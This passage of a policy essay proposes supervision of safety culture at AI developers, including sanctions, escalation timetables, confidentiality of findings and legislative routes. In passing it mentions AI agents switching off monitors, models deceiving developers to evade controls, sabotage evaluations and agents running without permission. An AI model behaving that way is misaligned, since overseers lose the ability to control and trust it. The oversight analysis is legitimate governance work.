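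Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern that it could affect the whole EU. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request can face the 3 per cent fine. If a provider offers to reduce the risk itself, the Commission can make the promise binding, much as APRA did with ANZ. But neither article mentions a culture in which staff are afraid to speak, so the Commission would have to connect the fear to a breach of the Act or a serious risk in a model. It also has few options between a conversation and a formal request.

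### Sanctions that depend on other people

Both APRA and the Federal Reserve made the banks hire outside reviewers. An outside monitor would be a poor punishment for an AI developer because it costs little, but a supervisor needs someone to check whether the company has kept its promises. The supervisor should choose the monitor at the company's expense, as British regulators can when they commission a skilled person's report.

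Required spending on safety would be closer to Mehta's buffer. The supervisor might order a company with an uncorrected finding to devote a further 5 per cent of its research computing to safety. Managers would quickly relabel much of their existing research as safety research. A narrower order, such as paying an outside team to attack every new monitoring system, is harder to evade but does nothing for staff who are afraid.

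Tarullo notes that banks with poor ratings pay higher premiums for deposit insurance. The American nuclear industry's mutual insurer also takes account of confidential peer ratings. Developers could similarly have to insure themselves against harm to others, with premiums that rose with uncorrected findings. Suppose each had to buy $1 billion of cover at an annual premium of 1 per cent, and a poor record doubled the premium. A developer with a poor record would pay an extra $10 million a year, which Anthropic earns in less than an hour and a half.

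Insurers have hardly any past AI accidents on which to base a fair price, and a catastrophe would cost far more than a policy would pay. Compulsory insurance would mainly help by compensating victims of smaller accidents. If the supervisor wanted insurance to influence behaviour, it would have to set the premium surcharge itself, because insurers would not see the supervisor's findings.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a different use of liability. Developers could choose to submit to government-authorised private bodies, which would check that the developers met a heightened standard of care. In return, the law would protect developers from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Several of these bodies would compete, and Ball thinks they would adapt faster than a single government regulator.

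A supervisor could suspend this protection for a company that ignored its findings. The threat would be serious for a company with many customers, but the company would lose money only if somebody sued. The protection would also give developers less reason to be careful. A growth limit would affect a company without a lawsuit and would not weaken its reasons to be careful.

### Personal duties for executives

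Owners bear the cost of most of these sanctions, but a few executives decide how to handle bad news. ANZ's agreement affects those executives. A responsible executive or the chair of a board committee must confirm in writing that the bank has completed its reforms, and the bank must include responsibility for the plan in executives' pay scorecards.

An AI supervisor could ask the chief executive to name one person responsible for each uncorrected finding, and delay part of that person's share awards until examiners closed the finding. Shares matter more than bonuses at companies whose value is rising fast. The sanction is quick and inexpensive to impose, and it affects people who can correct the problem.

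*Who Can Say No?* recommends naming a person responsible for every consequential decision and making a record before anyone acts on it. The record would include who objected and whether the decision could still be reversed. If the decision turned out badly, reviewers would judge whether the person had weighed the evidence and answered the warnings, because judging the result would lead executives to avoid even sensible decisions that might go wrong. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that naming someone serves no purpose if the record can never lead to consequences.

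Companies usually abuse a requirement to name a responsible person by naming somebody junior. The statute should require them to name an executive with authority over the budget and the launch date. It should also prevent them from replacing that person just before the deadline to claim a fresh start.

### How the substitutes compare

The table scores each sanction on the qualities that make a capital add-on useful. The scores assume that the law treats an uncorrected governance finding as an unsafe practice.

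| Sanction | Adjustable in small steps | Speed | Reversible | Immediate cost to owners | What supervisors must show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital add-on, for banks | Yes | Days | Yes | Modest and continuing | Weak risk management |
| Limit on training compute | Yes | Weeks, if counting rules exist | Yes | High for a growing company | Uncorrected finding |
| Limit on headcount | Yes | Weeks | Yes | Low | Uncorrected finding |
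| Perplexity limit | Yes | Months | Yes | High but avoidable | Uncorrected finding |
| Delay of a model | Yes | Days | Lost time does not return | High | Uncorrected finding that affects the model |
| Required safety spending | Yes | Weeks | Yes | Low | Uncorrected finding |
| Outside monitor | Partly | Weeks | Yes | Low | Uncorrected finding |
| Insurance surcharge | Yes | Next renewal | Yes | Low | Uncorrected finding |
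| Fine | Up to a legal ceiling | Months or years | Seldom | One payment | A breach |
| Duties for executives | Partly | Weeks | Yes | Low, but high for the executives | Uncorrected finding |
| Emergency order | No | Immediate | Yes | High | Present or imminent severe harm |

A limit on training compute is the closest equivalent to a capital add-on, but it is much harsher, so a supervisor would hesitate to use it for a first failure. Duties for executives and an outside monitor can serve as milder sanctions. Emergency orders should be separate from this scale of sanctions. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes an order that could require a recall or a specific repair and would lapse after 72 hours unless the government goes to court. Examiners would have to immediately report any imminent danger they saw, even if no existing standard covered it, and their report could justify the order.

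### An escalation ladder

If a developer's on-call staff are afraid to stop a training run, the supervisor's rules might set out a series of steps, each of which happens on a fixed date unless a senior official signs a written reason for waiting.

| Day | If the company has not corrected the finding | Who feels it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Written finding; the company has 30 days to propose a plan | Managers |
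| 90 | A named executive answers for the plan and has share awards delayed; an outside monitor starts work | One executive |
| 180 | Training compute frozen at the average of the previous two quarters | Owners and researchers |
| 270 | Limit falls by 10 per cent; the supervisor may delay each new model by up to 30 days | The whole company |
| 365 | Formal charges, which can lead to removal of executives, and to fines if the company disobeys an order | Executives and owners |

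At Silicon Valley Bank, officials spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement. By then, under this timetable, the limit on training would have been in force for a month. An official who granted an extension would have to sign for it, and a reviewer could later ask that official why.

Automatic steps can punish a company for a mistaken finding, so the developer should be able to use the regulator's internal appeal before day 180 and get an answer within two weeks. Wells Fargo consented to its asset cap after its executives failed to talk the Federal Reserve out of it, so no judge had to decide whether the regulator could impose it. A developer might refuse to consent, so the statute should give the supervisor express power to limit training, with a prompt hearing if the company objects.

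Before imposing the limit, the supervisor should also decide what will end it. A condition such as "improve the culture of speaking up" would lead to the same sort of argument as "adopt and implement". Counting the runs staff had stopped would be clearer, but managers could produce any number by stopping cheap runs. A drill would be harder to fake, and examiners could run one by sending ten realistic alerts over three months without warning and requiring on-call staff to pause the run in at least nine cases. They would then interview the people who paused, and look at their next assignments and pay.

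If the company passed the drills, the supervisor could let it use half of the extra computing it had planned, as APRA halved Commonwealth Bank's capital add-on. It would lift the rest of the limit after a second set of drills six months later. The order should also list exceptions from the start, so that the company could still train a small update to close a security hole without negotiating while attackers were using it.

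## What to keep confidential and what to publish

Bank supervisors publish their heaviest sanctions and keep nearly everything else secret. An AI regulator would have to decide how much of that practice to copy. If it froze a developer's training compute for six months, rivals and investors would soon notice that the company had stopped starting larger runs and ask why. Employees who had told examiners they were afraid to stop a run would want the explanation to reveal as little as possible.

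### How bank secrecy works

The secret material is known as confidential supervisory information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) applies the term to anything that the Federal Reserve's staff create or obtain while supervising a firm, including examination reports, assessments, letters and requests for documents. Staff may not show it to anyone without an official need for it. If a bank director summarises an examiner's letter in an email, that part of the email becomes confidential too. The bank's own business papers are not covered, although the copies in the Federal Reserve's files are.

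The law forbids a bank to publish its own rating except in very limited circumstances, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*. Individuals can also face enforcement. *Confidential Supervisory Information* (Smith, 2020) describes a consent order that the Federal Reserve issued against a former bank employee who had apparently given an examination report to the press.

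Final enforcement orders are public, so anyone could read the terms of Wells Fargo's asset cap, but the bank's rating was confidential. The European Central Bank publishes somewhat more. Since 2020 it has listed the extra capital it requires from most of the large banks it supervises, though not the scores behind each figure. Australia's regulator announced the extra capital it required from Commonwealth Bank and ANZ and gave its reasons.

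American supervisors otherwise publish totals, which can be hard to interpret. About 80 per cent of banks with more than $100 billion of assets counted as well managed in the Federal Reserve's latest report, up sharply from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). The Federal Reserve had changed its rating system in the meantime, so an outsider can't tell how much the banks improved and how much the ratings became easier to earn.

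The FDIC and OCC have proposed letting banks share some of this material without asking first. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, welcomes the proposals in *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* (2026) because the present procedures slow down banks, their partners and their advisers. But the public would probably learn little more than it does now. The OCC's proposed definition of confidential supervisory information expressly includes internal agency memoranda and testimony about supervision, as Morrison Foerster's *Monthly Deposits* (2026) notes.

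### Which reasons for secrecy survive

One reason to keep a bank's rating confidential is that publishing it could cause a run. Suppose a bank has €90 million of sound loans and €10 million of cash, funded by €92 million of deposits and €8 million from its owners. A newspaper prints its poor rating, and depositors withdraw €30 million in two days. The bank uses up its cash and has to raise the other €20 million by selling loans quickly. If buyers pay 70 cents on the euro, it must sell €28.6 million of loans and loses €8.6 million. That is more than its owners put in, so the bank is insolvent even though its loans were sound.

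Fear of a run doesn't justify hiding findings about AI developers, because they have no deposits for customers to withdraw. After a bad finding, customers might switch to a rival and investors might demand better terms, but this would usually take months and wouldn't in itself make the company's models more dangerous. It could still do harm if a developer that was short of money cut its safety staff.

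Publication could cause a different kind of sudden harm. If a finding revealed that on-call staff ignore weekend alerts, attackers would know when to strike. A later model might also learn about the weakness, since developers train models on public text. These risks are a good reason to keep a security weakness secret until the company has repaired it, but not for years afterwards.

Model designs and training methods are trade secrets, so it is reasonable to keep them confidential. Supervisors can also hold less confidential information. In July the bank agencies said they would restrict the sending and storage of highly sensitive examination data, do more reviews on banks' premises, and tell a bank within 72 hours if its data had been compromised (Sanneh 2026, *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data*). AI developers also argue that published information could help rivals build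 dangerous models faster. That might be true, but the argument also serves the developers' interests, so someone else should judge it.

In supervising culture, the most important reason for confidentiality is that it helps people speak candidly. Employees will say very little if they expect to read their words in a newspaper, and a chief executive who might otherwise admit a mistake will be just as guarded.

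The main argument against secrecy is that it protects supervisors from criticism. Tarullo notes that outsiders have trouble monitoring supervisors, which makes agency leaders less accountable to Congress and the public. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could not know about its 31 open supervisory findings until after it failed. The argument is stronger for AI because a new regulator would have no track record to inspire trust, and the politicians who oversee it might want to protect one developer or punish another. People harmed by a model would also have had no warning and, unlike most bank depositors, no insurance to repay them.

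An AI statute should presume that findings will eventually become public and make supervisors justify each exception. It must also create those exceptions. In the United States, an exemption written for financial institutions protects bank examination files from freedom-of-information requests. That exemption would not cover an AI regulator, and the exemptions for trade secrets and personal privacy might not cover everything an employee said in an interview.

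### Nuclear power's two sets of judgements

American nuclear plants undergo two kinds of review, one public and one private. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at each operating plant and publishes most of their findings, coloured green, white, yellow or red in increasing order of seriousness. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island, sends teams that include engineers from other companies' plants. The teams give each plant a private rating from 1 to 5. At closed meetings, chief executives hear how their plants compare, which puts pressure on those whose plants did poorly.

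Dividing the work between visiting engineers and inspectors makes sense because staff will probably tell a visiting engineer about problems they would not volunteer to an inspector, and the public still has an official record of what the inspector found.

The Commission also publishes some findings about workers' fear of speaking up. In March 2016 it sent a public letter to the Tennessee Valley Authority about the Watts Bar plant, where control-room operators did not feel free to raise safety concerns. The letter named the group but no individuals. An AI regulator could publish a similar letter about a developer's on-call staff, provided the group was large enough that readers could not identify individuals.

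AI developers would find it harder to copy the private institute. Electricity companies have traditionally served separate regions, so an engineer from Ohio can study a plant in Georgia without learning anything that helps a competitor. Five AI developers competing for the same customers would not want one another's researchers reading their incident logs, so a private institute for AI would need its own staff. They could perhaps come from an organisation like METR, whose joint pilot with four developers included a private report for each.

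Such an institute would also need a duty to tell the regulator about serious danger. Even then, both the institute and the regulator could miss a problem. Inspectors and industry reviewers had been visiting the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years before workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

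METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, published on 5 November, is the best recent example of an evaluator seeing much more than it can publish. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on it from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR also studied data on Anthropic's training runs, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI, as well as test scores for unreleased models and the company's forecasts for a future one.

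METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The published part of the case relies on an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that Anthropic's score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that guess, if the pace had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help.

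According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could name these subjects but not describe what it had learned about them.

Readers could still follow the benchmark argument and try other assumptions. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a chart that includes unreleased models shows a faster trend than public models alone would suggest. But readers could not see whether the hidden measures agreed with the benchmarks. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that its stronger case is in the redacted part, and readers have to take that on trust. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were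 very uncertain about it.

METR also disclosed some details of how the work had gone. Anthropic had agreed to let METR check how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but dropped the check before METR reached a conclusion. A member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also warned that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. None of this reveals how to train a model, and readers need it to judge how much to trust the result. A government supervisor should publish the same kind of information about itself.

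The redactions have led to a dispute with Parliament. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business and trade committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers' work. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in a letter with the same title, that a reason not to publish information does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

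Byrne is right about the principle. Anthropic's reason for confidentiality concerns rivals, and legislators do not compete with it. The practical worry is leaks, because MPs have staff, political opponents and press contacts. A statute could name a few legislators who may read unredacted findings in a secure room, with an expert adviser to explain them. Parliament, rather than the company, would then decide who may oversee the supervisor.

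### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

A company can mislead readers without hiding a whole subject. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2 overall. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

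The public sentence was defensible, because 1.97 is less than 2 and Anthropic suspected its estimate was too high. But a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then. Someone who read only the public report would have had little reason to ask whether they had.

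A regulator could require companies to give a rounded estimate and a range whenever they tell the public that they are below a threshold. An estimate such as "about 2, and possibly between 1.5 and 2.5" would not help a competitor train a model.

The regulator should also compare the public and private versions and say whether the public one is a fair summary. Evaluators already do some of this work. In March, METR (2026) read the full text of Anthropic's report on whether its Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and commented on the redactions for the public version. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on automated research and thought it did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was that the report used a staff survey about the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because the sample was small and because of how Anthropic had framed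 the questions.

### Whether standards can form on private evidence

Cotra, who works at METR, argues that nobody can write sound safety standards without a shared understanding of how large the risks are now, what developers are doing about them and how well those measures work. If evaluators examine a company and report only a verdict, other people don't get the information they need to develop that understanding. She considers this a larger problem than misleading sentences.

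Cotra expects several benefits from publishing the evidence itself. Developers could learn one another's methods in enough detail to try them, which competition and the law make difficult in private. Scientists outside the companies could join the argument, and their incentives are different because an accident would harm them, while faster progress would enrich them much less than it would the companies' staff. Readers could also tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some things and won't have time to publish everything. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident explained its methods but omitted its prompts and code.

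This argument is persuasive for technical evidence. If one developer has found a way to catch agents that switch off their monitors, the other four should know about it. The argument is harder to apply to culture, where much of the evidence is what people said in private.

Suppose a finding rests on 15 interviews, about as many as METR held at Anthropic, and four interviewees describe the same argument before a launch. If the regulator published the transcripts, a manager who was there could probably identify all four. At the next examination, staff would tell the examiners that everything was fine, and Cotra's method would produce less evidence each year.

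But most of the benefits she describes don't depend on transcripts. A developer can copy a good practice if it knows, for example, that a rival lets on-call staff pause a run without a manager's approval, and how often they do it. An outside scientist can judge a survey from its questions and response rate. Evaluating the examiners is harder because someone has to check that their notes support their findings. The outside reviewers who check dropped findings could also read these notes, under the same duty of secrecy, and publish their opinion of the examiners' work. This would allow less scrutiny than open science, but the public wouldn't have to rely on the regulator's word alone.

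Supervisors also tend to treat candour as a single problem, although employees and executives fear different people. Withholding an employee's name protects her from her manager, but an executive fears customers, journalists and lawyers, so protecting him would mean withholding the finding itself. A regulator that wants frank conversations with executives has a reason to keep a new finding confidential for a while, because a board that expects press coverage will spend its time arguing over the wording. That reason weakens if the board does nothing for six months.

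Americans for Responsible Innovation answers Cotra's problem differently. In the Unicorn story, government testers get further than Unicorn's own staff in making a model carry out cyberattacks. The dispute stays private, but the group imagines the regulator later using it, along with findings from other developers, to set a minimum testing method for everyone. Standards can form this way because one body sees all the evidence. But outsiders could not tell whether a standard was any good, or whether a company had talked the regulator into a weak one. When the regulator issues a new standard, it should therefore publish the evidence behind it without naming the developers.

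### Sorting ten items from one examination

Under the same plan, each developer's safety framework goes into a public catalogue once the regulator approves it, so the company can't quietly change its promises. Letters of findings and the company's replies stay confidential. So do quarterly filings on how much of its research the company has automated, including the share of computing devoted to autonomous work and the share of AI output that people review. Examiners file their own estimates as a check. The public sees an aggregate report on all the developers.

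This is a sensible starting point, but the public would not learn that a company had ignored a finding for a year. The table extends the plan to an examination that found on-call staff afraid to stop a training run. "Delayed" means that the regulator publishes the item later, and "aggregated" means that it publishes only a combined account of several developers.

| Item | Treatment | What the public sees | Reason |
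|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Full text | People can hold the company to its promises |
| Account of the examination | Public | Methods, number of interviews, requests the company refused | Readers can judge the examiners |
| Overdue remedy | Public after 180 days | Subject and date of the finding | The company has had time to act |
| Order limiting training compute | Public at once | Terms, reasons and conditions for lifting it | Rivals and investors would notice anyway |
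| Findings letter and the company's reply | Delayed by a year | Summary without names | The board can talk frankly first |
| Results of alert drills | Delayed until the company passes | Number of runs staff paused | Attackers could exploit a current weakness |
| Company-wide survey scores | Aggregated | Description of common patterns | Publishing scores encourages managers to coach staff |
| Share of research work that AI does | Aggregated | Rounded range for all developers | Exact figures could help rivals |
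| Interview notes and small teams' survey answers | Secret | Nothing | Colleagues could identify the speakers |
| Technical notes on a gap in monitoring | Secret | Nothing | Other developers may have the same gap |

Developers would fight hardest against publishing overdue remedies. Suppose the supervisor sends a company a finding on 1 March about who may stop a training run. If the company corrects the problem by the end of July, nobody outside hears about it until the summary appears the following year. If the company does nothing, the regulator announces on 28 August that the finding remains uncorrected, and the limit on training takes effect the same day. Because the company controls which of these happens, its board has a reason to act that a permanently secret letter would not provide.

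The regulator should not need the company's consent to publish, but it should show the company the text ten days in advance and let it object on listed grounds, such as security or a trade secret. Embarrassment would not be a listed ground. If the regulator removed something, it would state the ground and say whether the omission affected its conclusion, as METR does. The timetable would not apply if the public were in danger.

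Developers should also be unable to publish only favorable findings. If four of the five developers released letters praising their culture, people would guess that the fifth had received a critical one. The rule that bars banks from publishing their own supervisory ratings would solve this, provided it covered only the supervisor's documents. An AI statute should state that employees remain as free to discuss what they saw at work as they were before the examiners arrived. Otherwise a company could use the regulator's confidentiality rules as another way to keep its staff quiet.

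For the survey patterns, the regulator should wait until a pattern applies to at least three of the five companies before describing it.

Before publishing any summary, the regulator could show it to a former employee of the developer, bound to secrecy, and ask who had probably talked to the examiners. If she named the right person, the examiners would rewrite the passage that identified the source. "An engineer on the night shift told us that he had been overruled" might become "staff described being overruled". If she could still identify the source, they would cut the passage.

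## Routes from voluntary access to statutory supervision

A regulator would need statutory authority to freeze a developer's training or publish findings that the developer has not fixed on time. No legislature has yet passed a statute that covers how a developer's staff respond to bad news. American developers have instead made promises to the White House and given a few outside evaluators access. These arrangements could be a first stage of supervision, but they could also persuade Congress that it doesn't need to legislate.

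### The accord and its deadlines

On 29 September President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general). According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny, and Washington is considering whether to give the agreement legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, criticized the terms, summarizing them as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

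The accord set no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force met the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

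The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 30 December with a firm it chose, for an audit of one product, and then cancel the contract in February. Still, six companies have made the same promise at once, whereas METR and Apollo negotiated their access one company at a time. The board committee would also be a natural place to send an auditor's findings, if the contract requires it.

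The task force is an awkward sponsor for culture supervision because its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. A researcher deciding whether to tell an auditor that her team is afraid of its manager may wonder which government offices will eventually read the audit.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills that were under consideration in early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI and would allow the government to block dangerous models.

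Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, have released the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff or customers used them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. CAISI could also require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. The three representatives also promise civil penalties and emergency powers, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

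Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). It would require government approval before any release of an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues think would formalise what the Trump administration already does. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, rather than officials.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original version on 23 July, seven weeks after a longer discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A licensed verifier would judge whether a very large developer's framework was adequate, and a separate auditor would certify that the developer followed it. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised this design for keeping detailed technical standards out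 of the law. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version.

Hashim and colleagues mention no provision in any of the three bills for officials to examine how a company's staff raise concerns. Yet some of the bills' provisions depend on staff raising them. According to the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), critical safety incidents under the July version of FRONTIER included a model deceiving its developer to get around controls outside a test. A company can report such an incident only if whoever notices it tells someone. At OpenAI in May, an internal team saw agents online without permission, and the company's leaders apparently did not hear about it.

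FRONTIER's compliance auditor would check culture only if the developer had made promises about it in its framework, so a developer could avoid the check by promising nothing. SAFE's embedded evaluators would be better placed because they would be on site every day. But if their legal task is only to test models, they may learn informally that a team is frightened and have no authority to ask its manager about it. Congress could fix this with one clause letting them examine all of a developer's affairs, as bank examiners can examine a bank's.

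The bills have also moved away from overriding state laws. In July FRONTIER's sponsors offered developers a single national standard, according to the Office of Representative Obernolte. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the longer draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its sweeping override of state AI laws made it harmful on balance. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators in September were still combining a duty of care and a power to block models with an override of state laws. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws.

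The three state laws cover transparency and reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes, so overriding them would not remove any existing supervision of safety culture. But it would probably stop New York from ever turning its new AI office into a supervisor.

Developers are lobbying over these laws while they negotiate with their evaluators. Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft was much weaker than FRONTIER and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. How generous a company is to its evaluators under a contract is therefore a poor guide to the statute it would accept.

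### An industry body under a federal supervisor

FINRA, a private body, writes and enforces rules for American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) proposes the same arrangement for AI developers. Google proposed a version in June. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for one to be working before the end of the year. Bloomberg then reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a similar body reporting to the SEC.

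Every developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join the body. Its examiners would audit each company's practices from the choice of training data to monitoring after release, and a model would have to pass safety tests even if only the company's own staff would use it. The body would impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model. A government supervisor would approve the body's rules and budget, hear appeals, and impose any suspensions and large fines itself.

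Thomas makes two serious arguments against a direct regulator. First, good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, and Congress does not let civil servants earn that much. Second, since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. The president could not remove the members of a private nonprofit board if that power belonged solely to the board. The board would be better protected than CAISI, though not completely, because the supervisor would control its budget and could veto new members.

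The industry's influence is harder to contain when there are so few firms. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, who are drawn from more than 3,000 firms. Under Thomas's proposal, independent governors would have two or three more seats than the industry, and developers would eventually elect their representatives, though at first each founding company might hold its own seat. With five developers on the board, there would be seven or eight independent governors. But a new independent governor would also need the votes of a majority of the industry governors, so any three developers could block a candidate who had embarrassed one of them.

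A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, to keep it from depending on any single developer. Google both supplies computing power and builds models, so some of the money would still come from a developer.

A small part of the plan is the most useful for supervising culture. Each developer would name safety officers to a joint committee with direct access to the board, and those who signed off on evaluations might need a licence from the body. A safety officer who lost her job after refusing to sign would keep her licence, and her counterparts at four other companies would probably ask what had happened. A developer could appoint someone who never refuses, so the examiners should look at how each officer got the job.

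This model allows for examining culture. In 2016, FINRA wrote to a number of brokers asking how they set and measured theirs. But a finding that staff at one developer were afraid to speak would greatly interest its rivals, so industry governors should not see findings about named companies. Thomas proposes that contested findings go to the board on appeal. In culture cases, only the independent governors should hear those appeals.

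### Contracts that are expensive to leave

A company can currently end METR's access without penalty. Parties that offer the company money could change that by making outside examination a condition of the deal, without waiting for Congress.

The federal government could buy AI only from developers that accept examination. Thomas would use this condition, along with an agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, to start the industry body before a statute exists. OpenAI has proposed something similar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a condition would bind companies only to the extent that CAISI has the staff to assess every new model.

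The amount at stake may also be too small. Anthropic would lose about 1.5 per cent of its revenue, at its latest quarterly rate, if it gave up $1 billion a year of government work. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government customer can use its contracts for purposes that have little to do with safety culture.

A lender might have more effect. A loan agreement could raise the interest rate by half a percentage point if the developer dismisses its examiner or refuses an interview. On a $10 billion loan to build data centres, that would cost the developer $50 million a year. An insurer could attach a similar condition to its premium. But the lender or insurer can waive the condition, and will be tempted to if the developer threatens to take its business elsewhere. Lenders also want their money back, which is a different aim from protecting the public.

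The most powerful contract would be for computing power, since a developer can't train a large model without it. A supplier that could suspend service would have nearly the force of Wills's conditional ban. But suppliers earn money from every hour of training, and Google sells computing to Anthropic while competing with it. The supplier should therefore never see the examiner's findings, only a quarterly notice from the examiner stating whether the developer is still giving the access it promised.

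A contract of this kind can't do everything a statute can. The developer can promise its lender not to punish staff who talk to the examiner, but an employee who is punished anyway may have no right to enforce a promise made to the lender. The examiner also can't compel a former employee to answer questions, or protect one whose exit agreement with a different company forbids answering.

| Route | Who examines | Information | Power to block a model | Culture | Effect on state law |
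|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord | Auditor the company hires | Whatever the contract allows | None | Only if the contract includes it | None |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Daily presence, frameworks, incident reports | Yes | No provision reported; evaluators could observe it | Keeps stronger state laws |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | Evidence for each approval | Yes, through licences | No provision reported | Keeps stronger state laws |
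| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verifiers | Assessments by verifiers | Yes | No provision reported; possible if the framework covers it | Keeps stronger state laws |
| FINRA-style body | The body's own staff | Audits of all stages of development | Yes, through required tests and suspension | Possible under its rules | Depends on the statute |
| Contracts | Examiner named in the contract | Whatever the parties agree | None, though a supplier could suspend computing | Only if the contract includes it | None |

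### What an institute could lose by gaining powers

In Britain the obvious starting point is the AI Security Institute, which already has the technical staff and the companies' cooperation. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that he wanted legislation to make the companies' testing agreements binding and the institute an arm's-length body. It is still part of the technology ministry. Parliament could adopt one change without the other, but giving the institute power over companies while leaving it under ministers would be worse than making it independent without that power.

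The institute is useful partly because it cannot act against developers. Engineers might show the institute's testers a flaw they have not yet fixed because they want help with it. If the testers could delay the launch, the developer would probably send a lawyer to the next meeting, and the engineers would show only what the law required.

In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration asked pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards and near misses, including their own mistakes. The agency could also suspend their licences, so there was little reason to expect frank reports. Since 1976 NASA has received the reports instead, well over a million of them. It removes the names, publishes the lessons and has no power to punish anyone.

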